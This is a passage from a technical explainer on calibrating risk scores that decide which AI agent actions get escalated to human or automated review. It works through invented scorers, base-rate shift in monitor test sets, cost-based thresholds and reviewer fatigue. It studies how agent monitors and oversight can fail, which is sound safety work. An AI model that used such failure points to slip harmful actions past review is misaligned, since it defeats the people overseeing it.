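Even a 5.5% rise would be easy to overlook, yet the third scorer misses 20 more harmful actions at the threshold. Ferrer and Ramos advise comparing systems using an application's own costs when they are known, not an average over all possible costs. Gopalan and Hu apply the same idea to miscalibration, measuring it by the loss from trusting a score in a given decision. For a threshold of 0.02, the simplest check is to count the harmful actions among those scored just below and just above it.

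### Confidence in the label

In papers on guard models, which are language models that screen prompts and replies for unsafe content, ECE often measures how closely a model's confidence in its chosen label matches how often that label is correct, rather than how closely a risk score matches the harm rate. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests nine guard models this way. Each model answers with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers compute a probability for each label from the model's internal scores for those words. The probability of the chosen label is the model's confidence.

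This puts opposite predictions in the same bin. When the probability of "unsafe" is 0.2, the model answers "safe" with a confidence of 0.8, which is also its confidence in answering "unsafe" when that probability is 0.8. Suppose half of an agent's actions score 0.2 and half score 0.8, and the harm rate in each group is higher than its score.

| Score | Harm rate | Gap to harm rate | Label | Confidence | Accuracy |
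|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | harmless | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | harmful | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The ECE is 0.1 when measured against harm rates, but 0 when measured by confidence in the label, because the average accuracy across the two groups is 0.8, the same as the confidence. The scorer understates the danger of every action, so its "harmless" labels are too confident and its "harmful" labels are not confident enough, and the two errors cancel in the average.

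If the scores are not grouped into bins, the label-confidence ECE can never exceed the harm-rate ECE, because merging groups can cancel gaps but can't create them. For scorer B, the label-confidence ECE is 0.0819 and the harm-rate ECE is 0.0895. The 8,000 actions at 0.05 and the 100 at 0.95 all get a label with 95% confidence. The labels are right 99.9% of the time in the first group and only 57% of the time in the second. Across both groups they are right 99.4% of the time, so the combined figure barely reflects the poor accuracy of the "harmful" label.

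The difference can be much larger in practice. On another set of voice recordings, where 2% of the pairs belonged to the rarer class, Ferrer and Ramos measured an ECE of 8.6% for the probability of a class and 1.8% for confidence in the label. The system's log loss was almost twice that of a constant forecast, and recalibration removed more than 99% of it.

Label confidence also assumes a cut-off of 0.5, because the model picks whichever label is more probable. An escalation threshold for rare harm is usually far lower. At a threshold of 0.02, the system escalates many actions that the model would label harmless, and a team needs to know how often those actions cause harm. Even a published label-confidence ECE close to zero doesn't provide that rate.

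## How can a score rank well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse?

Scorer B ranks the 10,000 actions exactly as well as scorer A, but its scores are about 9 percentage points too high on average. Scorer C keeps scorer A's four groups in the same order but scores them too low. Scorer D gives every action a score of 0.01. Scorer E also keeps scorer A's order, but its scores are all too high, by uneven amounts.

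| Scorer | 8,000 actions, 0.1% harmful | 1,500 actions, 1% harmful | 400 actions, 5% harmful | 100 actions, 57% harmful | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.929 | 0 | 0.0066 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.929 | 0.0895 | 0.0235 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.929 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0099 |
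| E | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.031 | 0.0135 |

The sum of a scorer's values over all the actions is the number of harmful actions it predicts. The true number is 100. The scores add up to 100 for A and D, 36 for C, 406 for E and 995 for B. A team that looked only at ECE would rate D as highly as A and above C, even though D gives every action the same score. If the team looked only at AUROC, it would treat A, B, C and E as interchangeable, yet a threshold of 0.02 sends 100 actions to the reviewer under C and all 10,000 under B.

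### Distortions that keep the order

B, C and E are monotone distortions of A: they change its values but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

One such distortion is overconfidence, in which a scorer gives low risks scores too close to 0 and high risks scores too close to 1. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes it in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each clue about a case as independent of the others. These classifiers usually produce probabilities that are too extreme, but they tend to rank cases correctly.

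Double counting evidence can make a score badly calibrated even when it ranks well. Suppose a clue is five times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. At a base rate of 1%, the clue should raise the probability of harm to about 5%. If a second clue always appears with the first, it adds no information, but a naive Bayes classifier counts it anyway and gives a probability of about 20%. Every action with the two clues gets the same inflated score, which is still higher than the score of any action without them, so the ranking doesn't change.

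Another distortion is a constant shift, which is easiest to see in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A probability of 0.05, for example, means odds of 1 to 19. A constant shift multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor, which adds a constant to their logarithm. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of medical risk scores, corrects for such a shift with a single number, chosen so that the average corrected score equals the share of patients with the outcome in a labeled pilot sample.

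That correction would help scorer C but wouldn't fully calibrate it. C's odds are about a tenth of the right value in its two lowest groups, a fifth in the next group and a third in the top group, so no single factor fixes all four. Scorer E is more irregular. It gives 0.015 and 0.018 to two groups whose harm rates differ tenfold, and AUROC ignores how close together two scores are.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) reports the same mismatch between ranking and calibration in a real agent monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.999 but poor accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

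### A score that matches only the average

Scorer D is the extreme case of a calibrated scorer that gives the same score to actions with different risks. A milder case is merging only scorer A's two lowest groups, which lowers the AUROC to 0.874. The two groups contain 23 harmful actions out of 9,500, so a shared score of 0.0024 is still calibrated. Lin and colleagues credit DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with separating calibration from "refinement". Scorer A has more refinement than the merged version, and scorer D has none.

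Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, describe many learning algorithms as working in two steps. The algorithm groups cases it treats as similar, then assigns each group the frequency of the outcome within it. The second step produces calibration even if the grouping is crude. They tested this on computer-generated documents whose true probabilities of belonging to a topic were known. A logistic regression model's estimates were far from those probabilities for individual documents, but the model was almost calibrated.

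Poor calibration is also easier to repair later than poor ranking. Given enough labeled actions, the recalibration that turns scorer B into scorer A works for C and E too. No function of D's score can improve its ranking, because all 10,000 actions would still get the same value. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls discrimination the hard part and calibration the fixable part. When the ranking is poor, *proxymate* (2026) recommends retraining, new input features or a different model rather than correcting the scores.

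### A change in the base rate

A scorer can also be calibrated on one set of actions and badly calibrated on another, because the share of harmful actions differs. Test sets for agent monitors usually contain a much larger share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that search records of agent behavior for hijacking or anomalies. In the test sets that also included normal behavior, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples.

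To see what this does to a score, let f₁(s) be the share of harmful actions that get score s, and f₀(s) the share of harmless actions that get it. If the base rate is b, then b · f₁(s) of all actions are harmful with score s, and (1 − b) · f₀(s) are harmless with score s. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm at that score:

m(s) / (1 − m(s)) = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [b / (1 − b)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common the score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. The second is the odds of harm before anyone looks at the score. Now suppose the base rate changes from b to b′ while f₁ and f₀ stay the same. Only the second factor changes, so:

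new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

In a test set where half the actions are harmful, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 before looking at its score. At a base rate of 1% they are 1/99, so moving from the test set to that base rate divides the odds at every score by 99.

| Score, calibrated at 50% harmful | Odds of harm at 50% | Odds of harm at 1% | Harm rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
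| 0.5 | 1 | 1/99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9/99 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 0.5 |

Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 test actions with a score of 0.9, 900 are harmful and 100 are harmless. If we keep all the harmless actions in the test set but only one in 99 of the harmful ones, the base rate falls to 1%. About 9 harmful actions then remain at this score alongside the 100 harmless ones, so 8.3% of the actions scored 0.9 are harmful.

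Because the factor is the same at every score, a change in the base rate is a constant shift that doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC. Suppose a developer calibrated the scores of scorer A's four groups on a test set that was half harmful. The scores would be 0.09, 0.50, 0.84 and 0.99. The ECE would be 0 on that test set and 0.18 on the original 10,000 actions, where it would be about twice scorer B's. The AUROC would be 0.929 on both.

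Elkan proves the formula for any two base rates. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, reach the same result by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. To measure the effect on decisions, they trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on data where one class made up 10%. It classified 90.1% of cases correctly, hardly better than the 90% from always choosing the more common class. Correcting its probabilities for the true base rate raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

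The correction requires that the scores were calibrated at the old base rate and that the likelihood ratio stays the same. Calibration matters because Elkan's theorem is about true probabilities, so any error in the original score carries over. The likelihood ratio stays the same if f₁ and f₀ don't change. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which uses the correction to adapt predictions of antibiotic resistance to a new hospital, states this assumption by saying that resistant and non-resistant cases must each look the same at both sites and only the frequency of resistance may differ.

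Webb and Ting's objection to ROC curves applies to this assumption too. Saerens and colleagues consider it natural when someone builds a training set by choosing examples only by their class, but a test set of staged attacks isn't built that way. Its harmless actions may also be unusual. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks, a detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. The sessions came from a synthetic benchmark, so that range may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that a team could know its base rate exactly and still be wrong by a factor of three about the harm rate among flagged sessions.

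When the assumption holds, the size of the correction depends heavily on the share of attacks in the test set. In ordinary traffic with a 2% attack rate, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a harm rate of about 48% if the score was calibrated on a test set with 16.5% attacks, the low end of the audit. If the test set had 86.3% attacks, the same score corresponds to a harm rate of about 3%.

### Errors that cancel between types of action

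Suppose a scorer gives a risk score of 0.03 to each of 500 shell commands, 28 of them harmful, and each of 500 file edits, 2 of them harmful. The score is 2.6 percentage points too low for the commands and 2.6 points too high for the edits, and it matches the overall harm rate of 30 in 1,000 only because these errors cancel.

Petersen and colleagues use a standard called calibration by groups for risk scores about people. Like multicalibration, it requires scores to match observed rates within each group. Applied to types of action, it would require a score of 0.056 for these commands and 0.004 for these edits.

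The overall match between score and harm rate also holds only while the mix of action types stays the same. If the agent moved to a project where 900 of every 1,000 actions at a score of 0.03 were shell commands, the harm rate at that score would rise to 5.1%, even if the scorer was the same and shell commands were as dangerous as before. The base-rate formula wouldn't describe this change correctly, because shell commands would make up a larger share of both the harmful and the harmless actions.

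Calibration errors can also cancel out across versions of a model or stages of a task. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of two versions of a model that always report 60% confidence, one right 50% of the time and the other 70%. The ECE is 0 on the pooled data but 0.1 for each version alone, so the researchers compute ECE for each version and then average. Lin and colleagues found that pooling the steps of agents' runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

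In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) looked for such errors between agents. The predictor estimates, while a coding agent is working, whether its run will succeed or fail, so that a developer can stop the run early. Cao trained it on some agents and tested it on others, using runs from ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems.

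Errors were similar for most agents, with a median difference between two agents under the same predictor of 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. But when the predictor forecast success for GPT-5 mini, its confidence was typically 13.8 points above the actual success rate. For forecasts of failure with Claude Opus 4.6, the excess was 11.1 points. Both figures are corrected for the agent's true success rate, so a change in the base rate doesn't explain them. Cao could not reproduce the pattern on a second benchmark, where the predictor made no forecasts of success. The finding is evidence that errors can be large for particular agents and forecasts even when the typical error is modest, but not that these two models are hard to predict in general.

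Correcting the score separately for each type also changes the ranking. Among the 1,000 actions at 0.03, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC within that group is 0.5. Scoring the commands at 0.056 and the edits at 0.004 raises it to 0.72. The rule that no correction can help scorer D doesn't cover this case, because the new scores use the type of action, which the old score left out. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* makes the same exception for recalibration methods that use additional features.

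### Are the two properties "fully orthogonal"?

Petersen and colleagues call calibration and discriminative ability "fully orthogonal" and give two examples. A model that always returns a group's base rate is calibrated but has no discriminative ability, as with scorer D. A model that returns slightly more than 0.5 for every positive case and slightly less for every negative one ranks perfectly, yet they call it "maximally miscalibrated". In their two studies of real data, on young people's reoffending and on depression, some groups did well on both properties, some on one and some on neither.

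The invented scorers also show that neither good ranking nor good calibration implies the other. A has both, B, C and E have only good ranking, and D has only good calibration. A scorer that gives every action 0.5 has neither, with an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.49. This is reason enough for a team to report the two separately.

Calibration does restrict the ranking, so "fully" is too strong. A calibrated score can't have an AUROC below 0.5. Suppose n₁ actions have a score of s₁ and n₂ actions have a higher score, s₂. Since the scores equal the harm rates, among pairs of one harmful and one harmless action from different levels, the harmful action has the higher score in n₁n₂s₂(1 − s₁) pairs and the lower score in n₁n₂s₁(1 − s₂). The first number exceeds the second by n₁n₂(s₂ − s₁), which is positive. For scorer A's levels of 0.01 and 0.05, 29,700 pairs are in the right order and 5,700 are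 in the wrong one.

If a scorer is calibrated, its AUROC can be calculated from its scores without any labels, because 400 actions scored 0.05 must include 20 harmful ones. Such a scorer can rank well only if it gives scores far from the base rate. For example, Petersen and colleagues' depression model was well calibrated overall, but its AUROC ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across groups, and people in groups with a higher AUROC tended to get more extreme risk estimates.

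Extreme miscalibration also limits how well a score can rank. An ECE of 1, the highest possible, occurs only when every harmful action scores 0 and every harmless one scores 1, which puts every pair in the wrong order. The example with scores near 0.5 has an ECE of only about 0.5. If half the cases are positive, no perfect ranking can have a higher ECE, so "maximally" fits in that sense. But at a base rate of 1%, a scorer that gave 0.98 to harmless actions and 0.99 to harmful ones would also rank perfectly, with an ECE of 0.97.

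Calibration restricts the values most tightly once a scorer has sorted the actions into groups. Infinitely many sets of values would keep scorer A's four groups in order, but only 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.57 are calibrated. Gao and colleagues describe two corresponding steps. The first chooses the groups, and the harm rates then determine the values.

If the harm rate falls anywhere as the score rises, recalibrating changes the order of the scores. Suppose a scorer has the same four groups as scorer A but swaps the scores of the middle two, giving 0.05 to the 1,500 actions with a harm rate of 1% and 0.01 to the 400 with a harm rate of 5%. Replacing each score with the observed harm rate for that group turns it into scorer A and raises the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.929.

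If a team insists on a correction that never reverses the order of two scores, the best it can do is merge the two middle groups at their joint harm rate of 1.8%. The resulting scorer is also calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.917. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* states that monotone recalibration can't improve AUROC, and that claim covers corrections that merge levels. This example is an exception when ties count as half, because a tie is better than an order that is wrong more often than right. *proxymate* avoids the problem by limiting its claim to strictly increasing corrections.

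## What must be true of the score if the threshold comes from the costs of harm and review?

So far we have taken the threshold of 0.02 as given. A team can derive it by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the harm the review would prevent.

### Deriving the cut-off

Let r be the cost of one review and h the average cost of a harmful action that runs. Assume for now that reviewers stop every harmful action they see and approve every harmless one. If an action has a probability m of being harmful, escalating it costs r and allowing it costs h·m on average. Escalating is cheaper when h·m is greater than r, which means when m is greater than

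t* = r / h

If one harm costs as much as 50 reviews, r is 1, h is 50 and t* is 0.02. The threshold depends only on the two costs, so a team can work it out before it has a scorer or knows the base rate.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) traces the rule to medical work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975 on the level of risk at which treating a patient becomes worthwhile. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that choose between acting and asking a human. The score in that paper is the model's estimate of its chance of being right, so the threshold is 1 − r/h. If review costs 1 and harm costs 50, the model should escalate whenever its estimate is below 98%.

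*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay, and estimates the cost of an undetected error by projecting the business lost when customers leave. For an agent, r should probably also include the time the agent spends waiting, and h will often be little better than a guess. With scorer A, a guess may be good enough, because none of its scores lies between 0.01 and 0.05 and any h from 20 to just under 100 therefore leads to the same decisions.

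Here is what a threshold of 0.02 costs with each of the five scorers.

| Scorer | Actions escalated | Harmful actions missed | Cost of reviews | Cost of harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 23 | 500 | 1,150 | 1,650 |
| B | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| C | 100 | 43 | 100 | 2,150 | 2,250 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| E | 500 | 23 | 500 | 1,150 | 1,650 |

With no review at all, the 100 harmful actions would cost 5,000. Using scorer B costs twice that, even though B ranks actions as well as A does. Scorer E is badly calibrated but costs no more than A. Scorer C has about a fifth of E's expected calibration error (0.0064 against 0.031), but it costs 600 more than E.

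### The same-side condition

E's scores are wrong by as much as 0.42, but no error puts a group on the wrong side of the 0.02 threshold. The groups scored 0.015 and 0.018 have harm rates of 0.001 and 0.01, both below the threshold, and the groups scored 0.40 and 0.99 have harm rates of 0.05 and 0.57, both above it. C is wrong only at 0.01, a score it gives to 400 actions with a harm rate of 0.05, so the system allows actions that are worth reviewing.

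At every score the model gives, m(s) must therefore be on the same side of t* as s, unless m(s) equals t*, in which case both decisions have the same expected cost. When this holds, no other rule based only on the score can do better. Calibration guarantees this because it means m(s) equals s, but a single threshold doesn't require it.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, illustrate this with a weather forecast. On half the days the forecast chance of rain is 0.4, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half the forecast is 0.6, and it rains on 80%. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing from this error, because corrected forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would lead to the same choices.

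When the condition fails, the loss is easy to calculate. For each action on the wrong side, the system pays r when it could have paid h·m(s), or the reverse. With n(s) for the number of actions at score s,

avoidable cost = Σ n(s) · |h·m(s) − r|

where the sum covers only the scores that are on the opposite side of t* from their harm rates. For C, this is 400 × |50 × 0.05 − 1| = 600. For B, it is 8,000 × 0.95 for the safest group plus 1,500 × 0.5 for the next, or 8,350. These are exactly the amounts by which C and B cost more than A. Gopalan and Hu give the same expression, up to a scale factor, as the loss from trusting a miscalibrated score in a decision between two options.

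In this formula, a score matters only for which side of the threshold it falls on. The avoidable cost is 600 whether C gives its 400 misjudged actions scores of 0.019 or 0.0001. Checking the average score can also miss the error. The earlier scorer that gave these 400 actions 0.015 and the 8,000 safest ones 0.00275 predicts the correct total of 100 harmful actions, but it also has an avoidable cost of 600.

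Because of this, a uniform bias raises costs in steps. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost increases with the size of a systematic bias in the model's estimates, but when scores have gaps between them, a small bias may not raise it. Adding 0.005 to all of scorer A's scores changes no decision, while adding 0.01 brings 1,500 actions up to the threshold and wastes 750.

### What full calibration adds

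Scorer E leads to the right decisions at a threshold of 0.02, but not at every threshold. Suppose the team decides that a harm costs 60 reviews instead of 50. The threshold falls to 0.0167, and the system escalates the 1,500 actions that E scores at 0.018. Their harm rate is only 0.01, so reviewing them costs more than the harm it prevents. The total cost is 2,480 with E and 1,880 with A. With r at 1, E works for any h from 20 to 55, largely by luck.

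If s differs from m(s), the decision is wrong whenever the costs put t* between them, so only a calibrated scorer is right for all costs. Gopalan and Hu prove this for decisions with any number of options. They show that people who treat calibrated scores as true probabilities can't improve their results by using the scores differently, and that if this holds for every decision, the scores must be calibrated.

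*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with "no surprises", the guarantee that someone who acts on calibrated scores suffers the loss the scores predicted. Scorer A's scores for the allowed actions add up to 23, so a team can forecast a total cost of 1,650 before it has any labels. E's scores for the allowed actions add up to 147, which gives a forecast of 7,850. A team using E would therefore badly misjudge whether the whole system was worth running, even though it would make the right decisions about individual actions. With C, the forecast is 415, and the true cost is more than five times that.

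Medical statisticians have argued most forcefully for calibration, since doctors often apply one agreed threshold to different models. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster et al., 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on 2 million British patients, QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206. Many of the extra men had a true risk below 20%.

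The example shows what goes wrong when people set a threshold as a probability but the score isn't one. It doesn't show that NICE Framingham was the worse model for every use. A higher cut-off on its scores would have selected fewer men, and most of the difference would probably have disappeared because the two models rank patients about equally well. But nobody could have found that cut-off from the costs of treatment alone.

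Van Calster and colleagues also point out that some people read the number itself. A couple considering fertility treatment may decide based on their predicted chance of a live birth, and an inflated figure misleads them however well the model ranks couples. The same could happen to a reviewer who sees the risk score next to the command. If scores of 0.40 turn out to mean harm only one time in 20, the reviewer may well stop taking the scores seriously.

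Telling the model the costs and letting it decide whether to escalate was not a reliable way to avoid calibration when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested it. They set the cost of a wrong answer at four times that of an escalation and told the models how accurate predictions of that kind were, so the models could work out the right choice by arithmetic. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose the option with the lower expected cost in 62.0% of cases without the cost information and 63.9% with it. Adding extended reasoning raised that to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1% with both the cost information and extended reasoning. Larger current models may do better, but one line of code can divide r by h without error.

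### How much can miscalibration cost?

Most teams that know anything about a scorer's calibration know its ECE, which sets an upper bound on the avoidable cost. If t* lies between s and m(s), it is no farther from m(s) than s is. The avoidable cost is therefore at most h times the number of actions times the ECE. The bound is about 3,200 for C, where the true figure is 600, and about 15,300 for E, where the true figure is zero.

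The ceiling is too high to be much use when harm is rare. To be sure that miscalibration adds no more than 10% to scorer A's cost of 1,650, a team would need an ECE below 0.00033. That is about a quarter of the ECE typically measured for a perfectly calibrated scorer on a sample of 10,000 actions.

Hu and Wu ask how large the loss can be across all decisions. For one decision, they measure the average improvement in payoff from replacing each score with its harm rate. The largest such improvement, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, is the calibration decision loss (CDL). They show that

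ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

These bounds put the CDL between about 0.001 and 0.06 for scorer E, and between about 0.00004 and 0.013 for scorer C. The ranges overlap, so ECE doesn't determine which scorer has the larger worst-case loss.

The loss from a given amount of miscalibration also grows with the stakes. Suppose a model scores every action at 0, so the system allows them all, and 3% of the actions are harmful. With h at 50, allowing an action costs 1.5 on average and reviewing it would cost 1, so the system wastes 0.5 per action. With h at 1,000, it wastes 29. Rothblum and Yona give the reverse example, in which a model scores every case at 1, slightly fewer than all of them are positive, and false alarms are very expensive. The regret, or extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight, grows with the product of the miscalibration and the cost ratio.

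They then find the threshold that minimizes the worst possible regret when only a limit on the calibration error is known. If the gap between score and harm rate could be as large as 0.02 at any score, a threshold of 0.02 should stay where it is. If the gap could be 0.03, the threshold should drop to 0.01, and if it could be 0.04 or more, the system should escalate everything. When the limit is on ECE instead, the threshold starts to fall once the limit exceeds t*, and for a t* this low it immediately falls almost to zero.

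That advice is sensible for someone with no other information, but wasteful for someone who could get more. Under the ECE version, a team with scorer E would review almost everything, at a total cost of 10,000 instead of 1,650. A team with scorer C would keep its threshold and keep wasting 600. Rothblum and Yona tested the approach on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury. For patients with hypoxia (a lack of oxygen), the model was poorly calibrated, and at some thresholds using it was worse than not using it. The cautious threshold removed almost all of that harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming a large calibration error made decisions worse.

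In general, nobody can measure the CDL directly, though that would be better than bounding it. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why using a calibrated forecaster whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample every score is different, so someone looking back could match each score to its own outcome and appear to improve greatly on the forecasts. The measured loss therefore stays above 1/9 however large the sample is, even though the true loss is zero.

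Researchers have found two ways around this. Gopalan and colleagues compare the scores only with corrections from a restricted family, such as those that never reverse the order of two scores, and show that the loss can then be estimated from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues object that a restricted family can miss some kinds of miscalibration. They propose that decision makers round the scores before acting on them, so that each rounded score has many outcomes. A language model that writes only a few round numbers has in effect already rounded its scores. A team with one threshold has a much easier problem than either group's, because it needs to know only whether each harm rate is above or below t*.

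### What ranking adds

Scorer D meets the same-side condition because its only score, 0.01, and its harm rate are both below the threshold. Its avoidable cost is zero, but its total cost is 5,000, the same as with no review. The condition ensures that a team gets the most out of a score, but D gives every case the same score, so it can't help the team choose which cases to review.

For a scorer that meets the condition, the total cost is

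Σ n(s) · min(r, h·m(s))

because the system pays the smaller of the two costs at every score. This is the lowest cost that any rule based on the score alone can reach. It is 1,650 for A, B, C and E, since all four sort the actions into the same groups, and 5,000 for D. A scorer that separated harmful from harmless actions perfectly would bring it down to 100, the price of reviewing the 100 harmful ones.

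AUROC is a rough guide to this minimum, because ranking helps only when it puts actions on different sides of t*. The rival scorer whose ROC curve crossed scorer A's has the same AUROC of 0.929. Even if the rival were calibrated, the system would escalate 2,007 actions and miss one harmful one, for a total of 2,057. If a harm counted as 200 reviews instead of 50, the rival would be the better choice, with a total of 2,207 against 3,600 for A. Merging scorer A's two lowest groups lowers its AUROC to 0.874 but doesn't change the total at a threshold of 0.02, because the system allows both groups anyway.

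The minimum also applies only to rules that use nothing but the score. Gao and colleagues state this limit in their proof that a threshold based on costs is optimal for a calibrated score. In the earlier example, the 1,000 actions with a score of 0.03 were 500 shell commands, 28 of them harmful, and 500 file edits, 2 of them harmful. At a threshold of 0.02, the system escalates all of them, at a cost of 1,000. A rule that also used the type of action would escalate the commands, at a cost of 500, and allow the edits, where the two harmful ones would cost 100, for a total of 600.

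No correction that uses only the score could save the 400 saved here. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the regret from imperfect probabilities into a part that recalibration removes and a part that it doesn't, called grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different risks. The paper provides estimates for both parts, so that a team can tell whether further training is worthwhile.

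### When the stakes differ between actions

Using a single value of h means assigning the same cost to every harmful action. Suppose that 500 of the 1,500 actions that scorer A puts at 0.01 affect a production database, where a harmful action costs as much as 500 reviews, and that 5 of them are harmful. A threshold of 0.02 allows all 500, and the resulting harm costs as much as 2,500 reviews, when 500 reviews would have prevented it. For these actions, t* is 1/500, or 0.002. For edits to scratch files, where a harmful action might cost only as much as 5 reviews, t* is 0.2, and reviewing an action with a score of 0.05 costs more than it saves on average.

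A team can give each class of action its own threshold, or it can multiply the score by h and escalate when the result is at least r. The second method sets a fixed threshold on expected harm instead of probability, and it works only if the score is a probability. If the score were a severity rating, multiplying it by h would count severity twice.

When stakes differ between actions, the same-side condition must hold at every cut-off in use, with m(s) measured among actions that share both the score and the stakes. Scorer E would no longer meet this condition. If 1,000 of the 8,000 actions it scores at 0.015 touched the production database and had the usual harm rate of 0.001, the system would spend 1,000 on reviews to prevent an expected 500 in damage. The more cut-offs a team uses, the closer it comes to needing full calibration.

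*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs for review by how likely they are to be wrong, how much the error matters, what a review costs and whether a reviewer could do anything about the error. On its benchmark, this ranking left less risk than ranking by the chance of error alone, though the result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

### When the reviewer misses things

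The derivation assumed that reviewers stop every harmful action they see. Suppose they stop only a share q. An escalated action then costs r plus the harm that slips through, r + (1 − q)·h·m, and an allowed one still costs h·m. Escalating is cheaper when q·h·m is greater than r, so the cut-off rises to

t* = r / (q·h)

The less a review achieves, the more dangerous an action has to be before the review is worth paying for.

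The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so q was 0.136. With r at 1 and h at 50, this raises t* from 0.02 to 0.147. At a threshold of 0.02, scorer A's 500 escalations would stop about 10 harmful actions, and the total cost would be 4,977, only 23 less than with no review. At 0.147, the system would escalate only the 100 actions scored 0.57, and the total cost would be 4,713. Late in their sessions, the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate t* would be 0.4.

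Raising the threshold can make a scorer fail the same-side condition it used to meet. Scorer E gives 0.40 to the 400 actions with a harm rate of 0.05. Both numbers are above the old t* of 0.02, but the harm rate is below the new t* of 0.147, so the system keeps escalating actions that it should now allow. Using E would still cost 4,977.

13.6% is probably too low for a system that escalates selectively. The testers saw one dangerous command among a series of ordinary prompts, and they knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. About one in six or seven of scorer A's escalations is harmful, so its reviewers would have more reason to look closely. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that attention depends on what people are asked. Users reject 3% of requests to run individual actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The safest course is to measure q on the actions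 the system escalates, for instance by slipping in staged ones that can't do damage.

The review can also be automated. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. With q = 0.89, the cut-off would be 0.022, and scorer A's total would be about 2,070 if an automated review cost as much as a human one. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and the check may do worse on subtle ones.

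So far q has been a constant, but it may depend on the threshold. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 actions, the smallest share of dangerous actions ran when the system escalated 64% of all actions. That share was 42%, compared with 57% when the system escalated everything. Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people.

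The test set also had an unusually high share of dangerous actions, 83 of 125. Letting through an action that should be blocked counted as 50 times worse than a needless escalation, and before accounting for fatigue, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan attributes this to the cost ratio, but the high base rate must have contributed. In traffic where 1% of actions are harmful, the same ratio leaves most actions below the cut-off.

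Fatigue still changes the calculation if it is nearly as strong as Turan assumes. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions when scorer A sends them 100 actions, and 20% when it sends them 500. They would stop about 34 harmful actions with 100 escalations and 15 with 500. Each extra escalation then costs more than r, because it also makes reviewers less reliable on all the others. The right cut-off is therefore higher than r/(q·h), and a team can't calculate it without knowing how quickly its reviewers tire.

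## What must be true of it if the threshold comes from labelled data, a harm cap or a review budget?

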